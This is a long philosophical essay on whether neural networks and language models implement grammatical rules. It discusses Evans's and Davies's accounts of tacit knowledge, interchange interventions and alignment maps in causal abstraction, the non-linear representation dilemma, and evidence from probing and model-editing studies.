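Quine criticized Noam Chomsky's view that speakers follow rules they cannot state, so that one of two equivalent grammars can be right about them and the other wrong. He agreed that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since nobody learns an unlimited number of sentences one at a time. But he asked what could count as evidence for one equivalent grammar over another. The evidence would have to come from observable behaviour other than judgements about which sentences are well-formed, perhaps from a readiness to turn one kind of sentence into another. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered this criticism, but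 argues that he did not.

### A hundred sentences

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans approached the problem with a language small enough to list in full. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, which gives 100 sentences such as "John is bald". A theory of meaning for this language has to state the conditions under which each sentence is true. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on the debate that Evans started, compares three such theories:

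- The *list* has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. (An axiom is a statement that a theory assumes without deriving it from anything else.)
- The *word theory* has 20 axioms, one for each name and predicate, and one rule for combining a name with a predicate.
- The *merged theory* has only the 20 axioms, because the axiom for each predicate includes its own instructions for combining with a name.

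All three theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences. Evans proposed that someone tacitly knows a theory if they have a separate disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. So the list would be true of a speaker with 100 separate dispositions, and the word theory would be true of a speaker with one disposition for each word. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that the axioms on this view describe how speakers are disposed to form beliefs about what sentences mean, rather than what speakers believe.

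The difference becomes visible when speakers learn a new name. Suppose two speakers understand all 100 sentences, one through the list and the other through the word theory. Both learn an eleventh name from a single sentence, "Kim is bald". The speaker with the word theory can then also understand the nine other sentences about Kim, such as "Kim is happy", while the speaker with the list has learned only the one sentence.

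We can also distinguish the two speakers by which sentences they lose after an injury. If an injury destroys the word speaker's disposition for "bald", that speaker loses all ten sentences containing the word. Damage to the word speaker's dispositions cannot remove "John is bald" without also removing other sentences about John or baldness, whereas the list speaker could lose that sentence alone.

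A loss of this kind looks like overwhelming evidence against the list. If the list speaker lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is

$$\frac{20}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx\frac{20}{1.73\times10^{13}}$$

or about one in 870 billion.

However, this calculation assumes that the list speaker loses each sentence independently. The philosopher Martin Davies imagined a list speaker for whom this is false. The list is stored in a grid of 100 memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and a failure of supply can wipe out a whole row or column. If John's row fails, the speaker, despite using only a list, stops understanding all ten sentences about John, as the word theory would predict.

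Davies objects that the supply of nutrients has nothing to do with the information in the cells. He therefore added a test of revision. If the speaker discovers that "John" actually names a different man, one correction changes the meaning of ten sentences on the word theory, whereas correcting "John is bald" in the grid leaves the other nine as they were.

Revision can even distinguish the word theory from the merged theory. Suppose everyone begins to use these sentences to talk about yesterday instead of today. A speaker with the word theory can reinterpret all 100 sentences by changing the rule of combination, while a speaker with the merged theory has to make ten changes, one for each predicate.

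There could be a version of the nutrient story for revision as well, as *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* suggests. If the grid had a mechanism that rewrote the rest of a row whenever one cell in it changed, corrections would spread as the word theory predicts, because the process that updates the grid would be systematic. The speaker would still understand each sentence by looking up a single cell, which is not a systematic process.

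This matters for neural networks because training and use are separate processes. Training on one verb changes weights that affect many other verbs, so a network can learn a group of cases together without afterwards having one mechanism that handles them all. The order in which the 1986 past-tense network acquired its verbs is therefore weak evidence about what the trained network contained. Finding that out requires examining what causes each output when the network is in use.

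Whether to call any of this "knowledge" is a separate question. Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief, and Wright illustrated the distinction with a rat that avoids a poisonous food. A person who believes the food is poisonous can also use that belief to protect a relative or murder a rival, whereas the rat's state only keeps it away from the food. Similarly, a speaker's state for an axiom is useful only for speaking and understanding. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state is not knowledge of any kind. That may be right, but a network could still implement a rule without knowing anything, because implementation depends on what causes the network's outputs, not on what we call those causes.

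### Davies's conditions and a language model

By 1990, Davies had turned his account into a test for neural networks. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the test and argues that some language models may pass it. In Davies's sense, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single causal structure inside it accounts for all the cases that the rule covers. This is less than having the rule written in a database that the system consults, but more than behaving as the rule requires. Davies set three conditions:

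- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- *Causal systematicity*: if a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern, one component of the system mediates all of them.
- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs in such a group share a physical property that causes the system to process them with that component. (This use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.)

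A speaker who meets these conditions for "John" processes all ten sentences about John through one mechanism, activated by a feature the sentences share. The speaker with the grid does not meet the conditions, because each sentence activates a different cell.

Davies thought that the networks of his day didn't meet the condition of causal systematicity either. They represented a word as a pattern of activation across many units, and the pattern varied with the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" would resemble the pattern in "a cup of coffee" but not be identical to it. If the two inputs have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same component processes both, as the condition requires.

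Budding replies that Davies's third condition is too strict. She thinks it is enough for a language model to place inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space. The embedding layer does this when it turns each word into a vector at the start of processing.

Semantic description is the easiest of the three conditions to meet. A language model's inputs and outputs are words, which represent things by convention. But the list of 100 sentences also meets this condition, so the condition doesn't distinguish a rule from a list.

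Budding's relaxed version of syntactic structure has a similar weakness. The past-tense network would satisfy it for groups of verbs that sound alike, because the network gave those verbs overlapping patterns. Similar patterns tend to have similar effects, but someone who holds the eliminative reading would expect that too.

For single words, she may not need to relax the condition. The embedding layer of a transformer looks up each word in a fixed table, so "coffee" starts with the same vector in both phrases, except that some models add a signal for its position. Context changes the vector only in later layers. Veres raises a problem like Davies's for transformers, citing a proof about what they can compute. The proof requires "I" to have different vectors in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". But different vectors can still have a part in common.

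Categories are a harder problem. An agreement rule requires a feature that all plural subjects share, but *keys* and *dogs* have different starting vectors. Whether a trained model contains such a shared feature is an empirical question that the design of the embedding layer doesn't settle.

The argument therefore depends mostly on causal systematicity. Budding's evidence for it comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, some of them on an early language model called GPT-J. They took a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and disrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. Some of the most important were in the middle layers, in the parts of a transformer called multilayer perceptrons.

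Meng and colleagues suggested that these parts work like a memory in which a key, such as "Eiffel Tower", retrieves a value that includes the tower's location. To test this, they calculated a new value and edited the model's weights so that the same key would retrieve "Rome". The edits usually carried over to paraphrases of the prompt and left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding describes a similar case in which researchers edited a model to place the tower in Berlin, and its output then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

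This is evidence against the explanation that the model memorised a separate answer for every prompt about the tower, since changing one answer should then have left the others unchanged. It also gives Budding a reply to Quine, because two systems with the same outputs can respond differently when someone changes their internals. Researchers can make such changes to a network, but with human speakers they mostly have to rely on the patterns of learning and loss that Evans described, and finding a common cause in GPT-J would not show that people have one.

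Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, and gives several reasons for caution. The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases, and they sometimes changed unrelated facts. In many networks the same unit takes part in several unrelated tasks, so an edit may affect more than its target. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places the tracing method had identified.

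I think the last result is the most damaging. If researchers can make the model place the tower in Rome by editing any of several layers, a successful edit shows that a layer *can* control all the answers about the tower, but not that the unedited model produced "Paris" from a single entry in that layer. The common cause might be spread over many layers, as Budding suggests, or there might be several partial causes that an edit can override.

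A linguistic rule is also much more general than a fact about one tower. The paraphrases all mention the Eiffel Tower, so the shared component, if there is one, resembles the axiom for a single name in Evans's language. A rule of agreement would need a component that played the same role for *keys*, *dogs* and every other noun. Budding limits her argument to facts and relies on other researchers for the claim that language models represent grammatical rules. Her argument weakens Davies's general denial, but it does not show that a model meets his conditions for any rule of grammar.

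### Parts that have meanings and parts that do the work

A system is compositional if it builds the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Veres adopts the philosopher Ryan Nefdt's distinction between three ways a system can be compositional.

In *process compositionality*, the procedure has meaningful parts, which it combines step by step into larger meaningful expressions. *State compositionality* requires only that we can divide a representation into meaningful parts, however it was produced. For instance, we can analyse "bachelor" as "unmarried" plus "man", even if nobody combines those two ideas when learning the word. *Output compositionality* requires only that we can divide the system's outputs this way, even if we cannot divide its other states.

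Suppose that each cell in the speaker's grid contains a code in two halves, the first for a person and the second for a property. All ten cells in John's row then begin with the same half. A probe trained to identify whom a sentence is about from the retrieved code would be right every time. Although the codes have meaningful parts, the speaker retrieves each code whole and never combines a person with a property, so the probe's perfect accuracy is compatible with the speaker using a list.

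Veres concludes that language models have only output compositionality. He argues that researchers can observe structured states in them, but that these states do not reveal meaningful parts that cause what the network does next. This is a fair summary of what a probe can establish, but a probe reads a network's state without changing it, so its failure to reveal causes isn't evidence that there are none.

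### Four things that "implements a rule" can mean

The phrase "implements a rule" has at least four senses, and each requires more than the one before it:

1. *Matching outputs.* The system behaves as the rule requires. A language model puts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and chooses correctly in other sentences too. This is Quine's fitting, and a long enough list can do it.
2. *Decodable categories.* Someone can also read the rule's categories off the system's internal states. A probe finds "plural subject" in the model's vectors, just as it would find "John" in the grid of two-part codes.
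3. *Categories that cause behaviour.* Those states also make the difference to the output. If researchers change "plural subject" to "singular subject" inside the model, it switches from "are" to "is", and it does so whatever the noun. They can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's state on one input with its state on another. Davies's criterion belongs here, because it requires one component to mediate all the cases.
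4. *A step-by-step match.* Each step of a symbolic procedure has a counterpart in the network, and the counterparts affect one another as the steps do. For our small grammar, the network would set n from the main noun, keep that value while it processed "cabinet", and use it to choose the verb. An intervention at any of these points would have the effect that the grammar predicts.

Speakers with the word theory and speakers with the merged theory both have categories that cause behaviour, since each has one state for "John" and one for "bald". Researchers can distinguish them only with a step-by-step match, which shows whether combination is a separate step. Distinguishing the four-rule and ten-rule grammars also requires such a match. If a network matched the ten-rule grammar, researchers could in principle disable agreement for plural subjects without affecting singular ones, whereas in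 a network with a single agreement rule, disabling it for one should affect both.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, sorts research on what language models have learned about syntax into behavioural studies, probing studies and interventional studies. These correspond roughly to the first three senses. One successful intervention isn't enough to establish a step-by-step match. Researchers have to intervene on the different steps and check that the effects fit together.

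Pinker and Prince's definition of implementational connectionism requires the step-by-step match, because the network's structure must correspond to the structure of the rules. A model could have a "plural subject" state that controls its verbs and still not meet this definition, for example if the state depended on the main noun in some sentences and on a mixture of nearby words in others. That model would not be eliminative either, since the state would be meaningful and would control the verbs. Pinker and Prince would probably have classed it as revisionist.

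## Testing for implementation by intervening on a network

An interchange intervention can test whether a "plural subject" state controls which verb form a language model produces, but researchers first have to decide which of the network's activations to replace. With enough freedom in that decision, they can make almost any algorithm appear to fit the network.

### Causal abstraction

We can describe an algorithm as a set of variables, each of which gets its value from other variables. Subject agreement needs only one variable between the sentence and the verb, the number n (singular or plural) of the main noun. A network's activations are also variables, and the earlier ones determine the later ones. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network when interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

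Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to define implementation. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. We need a function $\tau$ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function $\omega$ that translates interventions in the same way. The core requirement is that, for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers,

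$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first, then apply it to the algorithm and let that run. The two resulting states must be the same. If we make no intervention, the equation requires only that the outputs match.

### One swap, worked through

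Suppose a language model predicts "is" after "The key to the cabinets", and we suspect that certain units in a middle layer encode whether the subject is singular or plural. We run the model on the *source*, "The keys to the cabinet", and record the activations of those units at the last word. Then we run it on the *base*, "The key to the cabinets", overwrite the activations of the same units with the recorded values, and run the later layers as usual.

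If the units hold the number of the subject, they now hold "plural", from "keys", and the model should answer "are". If they instead hold the number of the nearest noun, and the model makes the verb agree with it, they now hold "singular", from "cabinet", and the model should answer "is".

An answer of "is" would be hard to interpret, however, because the model also gave "is" before the swap and would give it again if the swapped units had nothing to do with agreement. The model's original answer is already evidence against the nearest-noun heuristic, which predicts "are" for the base sentence.

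A more serious rival would always choose the right verb, but in a different way. A *detour* algorithm, for example, stores the number of the nearest noun and whether the subject has the same number. The verb agrees with the nearest noun if the numbers are the same and takes the opposite number if they differ. For "The key to the cabinets", the detour stores "plural" and "different", so it chooses "is". It gives the same verb as the subject rule on every sentence of this form, so we cannot tell from the model's ordinary behaviour which of the two it uses.

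The table shows what should happen when we swap values into "The key to the cabinets". For the detour, we swap the values of the units that hold the number of the nearest noun.

| Source sentence | Subject rule | Nearest noun | Detour | Units have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are | is |
| The label on the bottles | is | are | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | is | is |
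| The key to the cabinet | is | is | are | is |

Only the first two sources distinguish the subject rule from the nearest-noun heuristic, because the two algorithms predict the same answer for the others. We need the last two to distinguish the subject rule from the detour. A researcher who used only sentences with two nouns of different number, because they seem the hardest, would find that the subject rule and the detour fit equally well.

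The usual measure of fit is *interchange-intervention accuracy*:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{\text{swaps after which the network answers as the algorithm predicts}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

A wrong hypothesis can still get a high score. We might make 1,000 swaps into our base sentence, 900 with sources like the first two in the table and 100 with sources like the last two. If the model followed the subject rule, that rule would score 100 percent and the detour would score 90 percent. But the detour's prediction would be wrong for all 100 swaps that could distinguish it from the subject rule.

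Researchers seldom expect a perfect score from a large network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes their aim as approximate causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues add that the best-fitting algorithm is not always the best explanation. Suppose a model follows the subject rule except with one rare plural noun, which it treats as singular. An algorithm with a special clause for that noun would fit perfectly. The simpler rule would fit less well, but it lets us explain the wrong verb as the result of the model misrepresenting the noun.

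### Finding the variable

So far we have assumed that particular units hold the subject's number and nothing else. But networks often spread a variable over many units that also carry other information. We can still intervene on such a variable, as a made-up network with two units shows.

Let $s$ be +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and let $c$ be the same for the nearest noun. The first unit holds $s+c$ and the second holds $s-c$. "The key to the cabinets" gives the units the values 0 and −2, and "The keys to the cabinet" gives them 0 and 2. Swapping the first unit's value between these sentences changes nothing, while swapping the second unit's value changes the number of both nouns.

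But half the sum of the two units is $s$, and half their difference is $c$. We can convert the activations into these coordinates, swap only $s$, and convert back. The base's coordinates change from (−1, +1) to (+1, +1), so the units get the values 2 and 0. "The keys to the cabinets" would have produced the same values. If the later layers choose the verb by $s$, the model now answers "are".

The function that converts activations into coordinates is the *alignment map*. It has to be invertible, so that we can return from the new coordinates to activations. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, and $\varphi$ is the map, then the network continues from

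$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_b)\ \text{with the chosen coordinates taken from}\ \varphi(h_s)\big)$$

In a real model nobody knows the map in advance, so researchers train one using a method called distributed alignment search. They choose a base and a source, work out the algorithm's answer after the swap, and adjust the map, but not the network's weights, until the network gives that answer. They then measure accuracy on swaps they did not use in training. Training pushes the map towards the result that would support the claim that the network implements the algorithm, so the strength of this evidence depends on how flexible the map is.

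### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before anyone trained an alignment map. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Chalmers (1996) examines this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B. Putnam assumed that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so its states in seven successive minutes, $s_1$ to $s_7$, are all different. If we define A as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall, on a suitable interpretation, implements the word processor WordStar.

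Chalmers replies that implementation also depends on what *would* have happened. If a gust of wind had cooled the rock at the third minute, the rock might have entered a state that has no label. The machine may also have states that it doesn't enter on this run, and the rock needs counterparts for those too. *Counterfactuals cannot count* is Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers about psychological states. Whether or not it succeeds there, we cannot leave counterfactuals out here, because someone who asks whether a model has an agreement rule wants to know what the model would do with other sentences.

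Interchange interventions test such counterfactuals directly, but Chalmers found that counterfactuals alone are not enough to block Putnam's argument. A device could match another machine's output for every input, keep a record of all its inputs, and have a dial with as many settings as we like. Each sequence of inputs would leave the device in a unique state, which we could label with the state the other machine would have reached after the same inputs. The dial would supply any states still missing. All the required counterfactuals would then be true. So such a device that always outputs 0 could count as implementing a program that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

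Chalmers's solution was to use machines whose states have several components and require a separate physical region for each component. The components then have to interact correctly for every combination of their states. A fake would need each component to record the previous state of all the others. With three components, it would triple in size at every step and be about $5\times10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admitted that such impossibly large fakes would still satisfy his definition. He suggested ruling them out by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but left the details open.

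The condition of separate regions is too strict for our two-unit network. The subject's number is spread over both units, so the network would not count as having that variable at all. But Chalmers also explained why some such condition is necessary. If an arbitrary function of the whole system can determine the value of each component, requiring several components is no longer a real constraint. An unrestricted alignment map is such a function.

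### Two algorithms in one network

The two-unit network's verb depends only on $s$, so the subject rule seems to be the correct description. We can replace the coordinates $s$ and $c$ with $c$, the number of the nearest noun, and $s\times c$, which is +1 if the two nouns have the same number and −1 if they don't. The detour stores these two facts.

In the new coordinates, "The key to the cabinets" is (+1, −1) and "The key to the cabinet" is (−1, +1). If we copy the second sentence's first coordinate into the first sentence, we get (−1, −1). Converting back gives $c=-1$ and $s=+1$, so the network outputs "are", as the detour predicts. The detour's other predictions in the table are also correct. Both algorithms now score 100 percent, although we haven't changed the network.

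Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. If a network meets five conditions, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives a perfect score. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
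- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof works because a single real number can carry unlimited information, so we can choose a map in which every coordinate identifies the entire input. Even the coordinate labelled "number of the subject" identifies the whole sentence, from which we can work out any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source while the others identify the base. No ordinary sentence produces this combination, so we can convert it back into any unused activations, and we choose some that lead to the algorithm's answer.

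A coordinate like this plays the same role as the record of inputs in Chalmers's device, and both arguments apply only to a system that already behaves correctly. The theorem therefore does not show that a model that gets agreement right implements the nearest-noun heuristic, because the heuristic chooses different verbs for some sentences. The theorem applies to algorithms that give the same result for every sentence, as Quine's equivalent grammars do.

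Although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of items and decide whether both pairs match or both fail to match. They then tried to align the network with an odd algorithm that copies the first item and leaves all the comparisons until the end. With 1,000 training swaps, a non-linear map scored over 99 percent on those same swaps. With 1.28 million, it never scored above 55 percent even on the training swaps, where guessing would score roughly 50 percent.

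The theorem does not cover their most striking result, because that result concerns networks that cannot do the task. They used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training. In the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers trained the alignment map, itself a neural network, on a million swaps. It reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

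The test could find the algorithm in a network that had none because a transformer with random weights still passes on information about the words it receives. The map could read the names and their order from the activations, work out the answer, and write back activations that produced it. The score therefore measured the map's ability to do the task and does not support either reading of the network.

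### Linear maps

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, whose coordinates are weighted sums of the activations. Our first map for the two-unit network was linear, but the second was nonlinear because it multiplied $s$ by $c$.

No linear map can make that network follow the detour. Suppose we change the nearest noun from plural to singular and leave the other stored fact as it was. Under the detour, "The key to the cabinets" should then switch from "is" to "are", so the swap has to raise $s$. "The keys to the cabinets" should switch from "are" to "is", so the same swap has to lower $s$. With a linear map, the effect of a swap depends only on the difference between the source's activations and the base's. That difference is the same in both cases, so the swap cannot do both. Requiring the map to be linear therefore rules out an algorithm that an unrestricted map would have allowed.

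The results from Pythia support the same conclusion. The model with 410 million weights began to master the task with names after about 3,000 steps of training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. So a linear result also needs a control in which researchers run the same search on an untrained copy of the model.

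A separate reason to prefer linear maps is that much of what a layer does begins with weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use linearly encoded information. But networks also compute non-linear functions, and they may not store every variable linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size, which is not a linear code. The three philosophers knew of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a large pretrained language model, but most researchers have searched with linear methods, which would tend to miss one.

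It is fair to suspect that researchers chose this limit because it gives the answer they want. On the task with two pairs of items, Geiger and others first looked for the algorithm's variables in groups of individual units and found no match. They found one after relaxing the standard to allow rotations of a layer's activations, which are linear transformations. Their defence is that connectionists had argued since the 1980s that networks spread information over many units, so there was a reason to allow rotations before anyone saw the result. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that linearity is the right limit. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear codes in their own results and say they cannot formally justify the preference.

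Linear tests are therefore more informative when they succeed than when they fail. If a linear map scores well on a trained model and badly on an untrained copy, this is evidence that training produced the variable. If it scores badly on both, the trained model may lack the variable or store it in a non-linear form.

One could also permit one kind of non-linear map. *Roots for Verbs* presents a version of the search in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, and tests it on English syntax. Permitting only one kind of map is much more restrictive than allowing every invertible function, but it needs a similar justification and the same control. Researchers who used probes had already argued over how complex a probe should be, since a powerful enough probe can learn the property it is supposed to detect. According to Sutter and colleagues, those researchers never settled the question.

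### New cases

Another remedy is to judge a map by how well it works on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with none of the same names, even their non-linear map failed on the untrained model with 410 million weights. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

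This control separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not, even with a flexible map. But it is one experiment on one task, and success with new names does not show that the model uses this algorithm, because another could also work for new names. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers would have to test swaps for which they would give different answers.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their defence of causal abstraction, but they do not make it a condition of implementation. They accept the theorem and still think that a network implements an algorithm if *any* alignment map connects the two. They argue that even a bizarre map specifies interventions that would control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, one variable at a time, as a causal explanation should. However, they do not think that every true claim of implementation is a good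 explanation.

On their view, a good explanation also predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether the answers to those two questions are the same. If the child does this last task by making two separate comparisons and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. A map that fits only the original shapes and faces gives no such prediction. A map can predict behaviour in new cases only if its variables are ones the system also uses to process unfamiliar inputs.

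This position is coherent, but it makes "implements" a very weak word. A model that meets the theorem's conditions would implement the subject rule, the detour and every other algorithm that chooses the same verbs. Saying that it implements the subject rule would then tell us only that it gets the verbs right, which someone who holds the eliminative reading could accept. The dispute over rules is about the stronger claim, which Geiger and colleagues would call a claim about explanation, so "implements" has to include the requirement to generalise in that dispute.

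Generalisation is the least arbitrary of these limits, because it doesn't assume that the network stores information in any particular form. Researchers still decide what counts as new. For agreement, they could train a map on "The key to the cabinets" and similar phrases, then test it with unfamiliar nouns, and then with a different construction, such as "The keys that the guard lost". A map that had memorised the nouns would fail the first test, but one that had found the number of the first noun instead of the subject's would pass both. It would fail only on a phrase such as "Near the cabinets the key", where the first noun isn't the subject. Failure is also ambiguous, since the map may have overfitted even though the network has a general rule.

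### Variables from linguistic theory

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* criticizes alignment maps as "almost unconstrained" and proposes linguistic theory as a source of constraints. Linguists have described many rules for speech sounds, ways of forming words, and dependencies within sentences, which researchers could use as templates. For example, the paper suggests turning a feature for vowel harmony on or off. In languages with vowel harmony, the vowels within a word have to match in certain respects.

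Taking the algorithm from a grammar book doesn't solve the problem by itself. The theorem covers linguistically motivated algorithms as well as arbitrary ones, so a researcher using a flexible map could find vowel harmony in a network whether or not the network uses it.

Linguistic theory is more useful when it predicts effects that nobody trained the map to produce. In English, the number of the subject affects reflexive pronouns as well as verbs, as in "The girls near the boy hurt themselves". Researchers could train a map only on the choice between "is" and "are", then swap the same coordinates in sentences that call for "herself" or "themselves". If the pronoun changed as the grammar predicts, the map would capture something more general than a way to force the right verb. This is also a test of generalisation, but the new cases follow from the grammar, so it is harder for researchers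 to choose easy ones.

The theory could also determine the result in advance. Researchers who consider only variables from existing grammars cannot discover that a model uses a state for "several separate things under discussion", as a revisionist might expect. A fair test would use the same kind of map to look for both this state and grammatical number, on subjects such as "the committee", where grammatical number and the number of people involved can lead to different verb forms.

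## Evidence that language models contain rule-like structure

Before researchers intervened on language models, they mostly used probes to decode grammar from the models' vectors. Probing is a weaker method than intervention, but it showed how much grammatical information the vectors hold, and disputes about it led to controls that later experiments still need.

### A tree in the distances between words

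In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for the structure of whole sentences in BERT. They used dependency trees, in which every word except one has a link to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so each noun is one link from "chase" and two links from the other noun.

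The probe is a matrix $B$ that transforms the vector of each word. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words, the probe estimates their distance in the tree as

$$d(i,j)=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Hewitt and Manning trained $B$ to make these estimates as accurate as possible. Positions in space can match a tree if each link has its own direction. Suppose $B$ sends "chase" to (0, 0), "dogs" to (1, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1). The squared distance from each noun to the verb is then 1, and between the nouns it is 1 + 1 = 2, as in the tree. For a new sentence, they calculated the distance between every pair of words and connected the words with the set of links that had the smallest total length.

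On newspaper text, the probe recovered just over 80 percent of the correct links between words from the best layers of the larger version of BERT. Linking each word to the next one gets just under half right. The probe recovered about 60 percent from a tougher baseline, ordinary word vectors passed through a network with random weights. The gap of more than 20 points is a better measure of what training added than the 80 percent figure.

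Some of a probe's score may come from the probe's own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word an arbitrary tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 17 and "runs" tag 3. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a linguistic property, such as part of speech, from a language model's internal representations. "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests probes on ELMo, an LSTM language model, using both parts of speech and tags assigned at random to each distinct word. A probe with a hidden layer was about 97 percent accurate on parts of speech, but it was also about 93 percent accurate on the random tags. A linear probe did equally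 well on parts of speech and scored only about 71 percent on the random tags. The hidden-layer probe's success is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have learned most of the answers word by word.

Hewitt and Manning's probe is linear, which makes this explanation less likely for the trees it recovers. But the probe doesn't show that BERT used a grammar to build those trees, or that BERT's later layers use them to predict words.

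### Grammatical sentences and likely ones

Language models learn to predict likely text, and likely text isn't always grammatical. People often produce sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", in which the verb agrees with the wrong noun. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models distinguish grammaticality from likelihood.

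Researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and corrupted a copy of each by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. Deletion, for example, turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?". For each of six models with 1 billion to 9 billion weights, they trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the corrupted copies, using the model's vector at the end of the sentence.

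Because real mistakes are seldom this crude, the important results come from sentences that people had judged for other purposes. On three English collections, the probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than the model's probabilities did, but it did worse when both sentences were grammatical and one was merely implausible. The probe therefore measured something more than likelihood.

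The English probe also worked for other languages. With the largest model, it scored a randomly chosen acceptable Swedish sentence higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one 83 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the model's probabilities. For Russian, the figures were 65 and 47 percent, where guessing gives 50. On closely matched pairs of Dutch sentences, however, the probabilities did slightly better.

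This is evidence that a language model has more than a scale of likelihood, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has rules. The spoiled sentences did not break any one rule in particular, and a model could arrive at a general score for well-formedness by adding up many small signs that something is wrong. It could do this without being able to state, or even follow, the rule of agreement.

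### From one neuron to many constructions

Boleda argues that probing could show that models encode syntax but not how they do it, and that the clearest evidence comes from newer methods. One of her examples is a 2019 experiment by Bau and others on a pre-transformer translation network. They changed the activation of a single neuron at the word "supported" in "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", and the French translation switched from the past tense to the present. Changing one neuron in the translation of "the interested parties" switched the Spanish from the feminine *las partes interesadas* to the masculine *los partidos interesados*. The article and the adjective changed along with the noun, as agreement requires.

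These neurons influence the output, but to conclude that they implement a rule, we also need to know whether the same internal state has the same effect in other sentences.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this on a pattern linguists consider central to syntax. In "I know who the man liked", the verb "liked" has no object after it, because "who" at the start of the clause already serves as its object. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. "It was the boy that the man liked" has the same pattern, with "the boy" as the filler. Most theories of syntax treat both constructions as instances of one general mechanism, although they look rather different.

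The researchers used seven such constructions and paired each sentence with a similar one that had no gap. A full stop can follow "I know who the man liked", but "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him". If a model has an internal state that represents a filler whose gap has not yet appeared, moving that state from the first sentence into the second should make a full stop more likely there.

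They looked for the state with a very restricted form of distributed alignment search, in which the alignment map has to pick out one direction $a$ in a layer's vector space. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ again standing for the base and source vectors, and $a$ of length 1, the swap is

$$h'=h_b+(h_s\cdot a-h_b\cdot a)\,a$$

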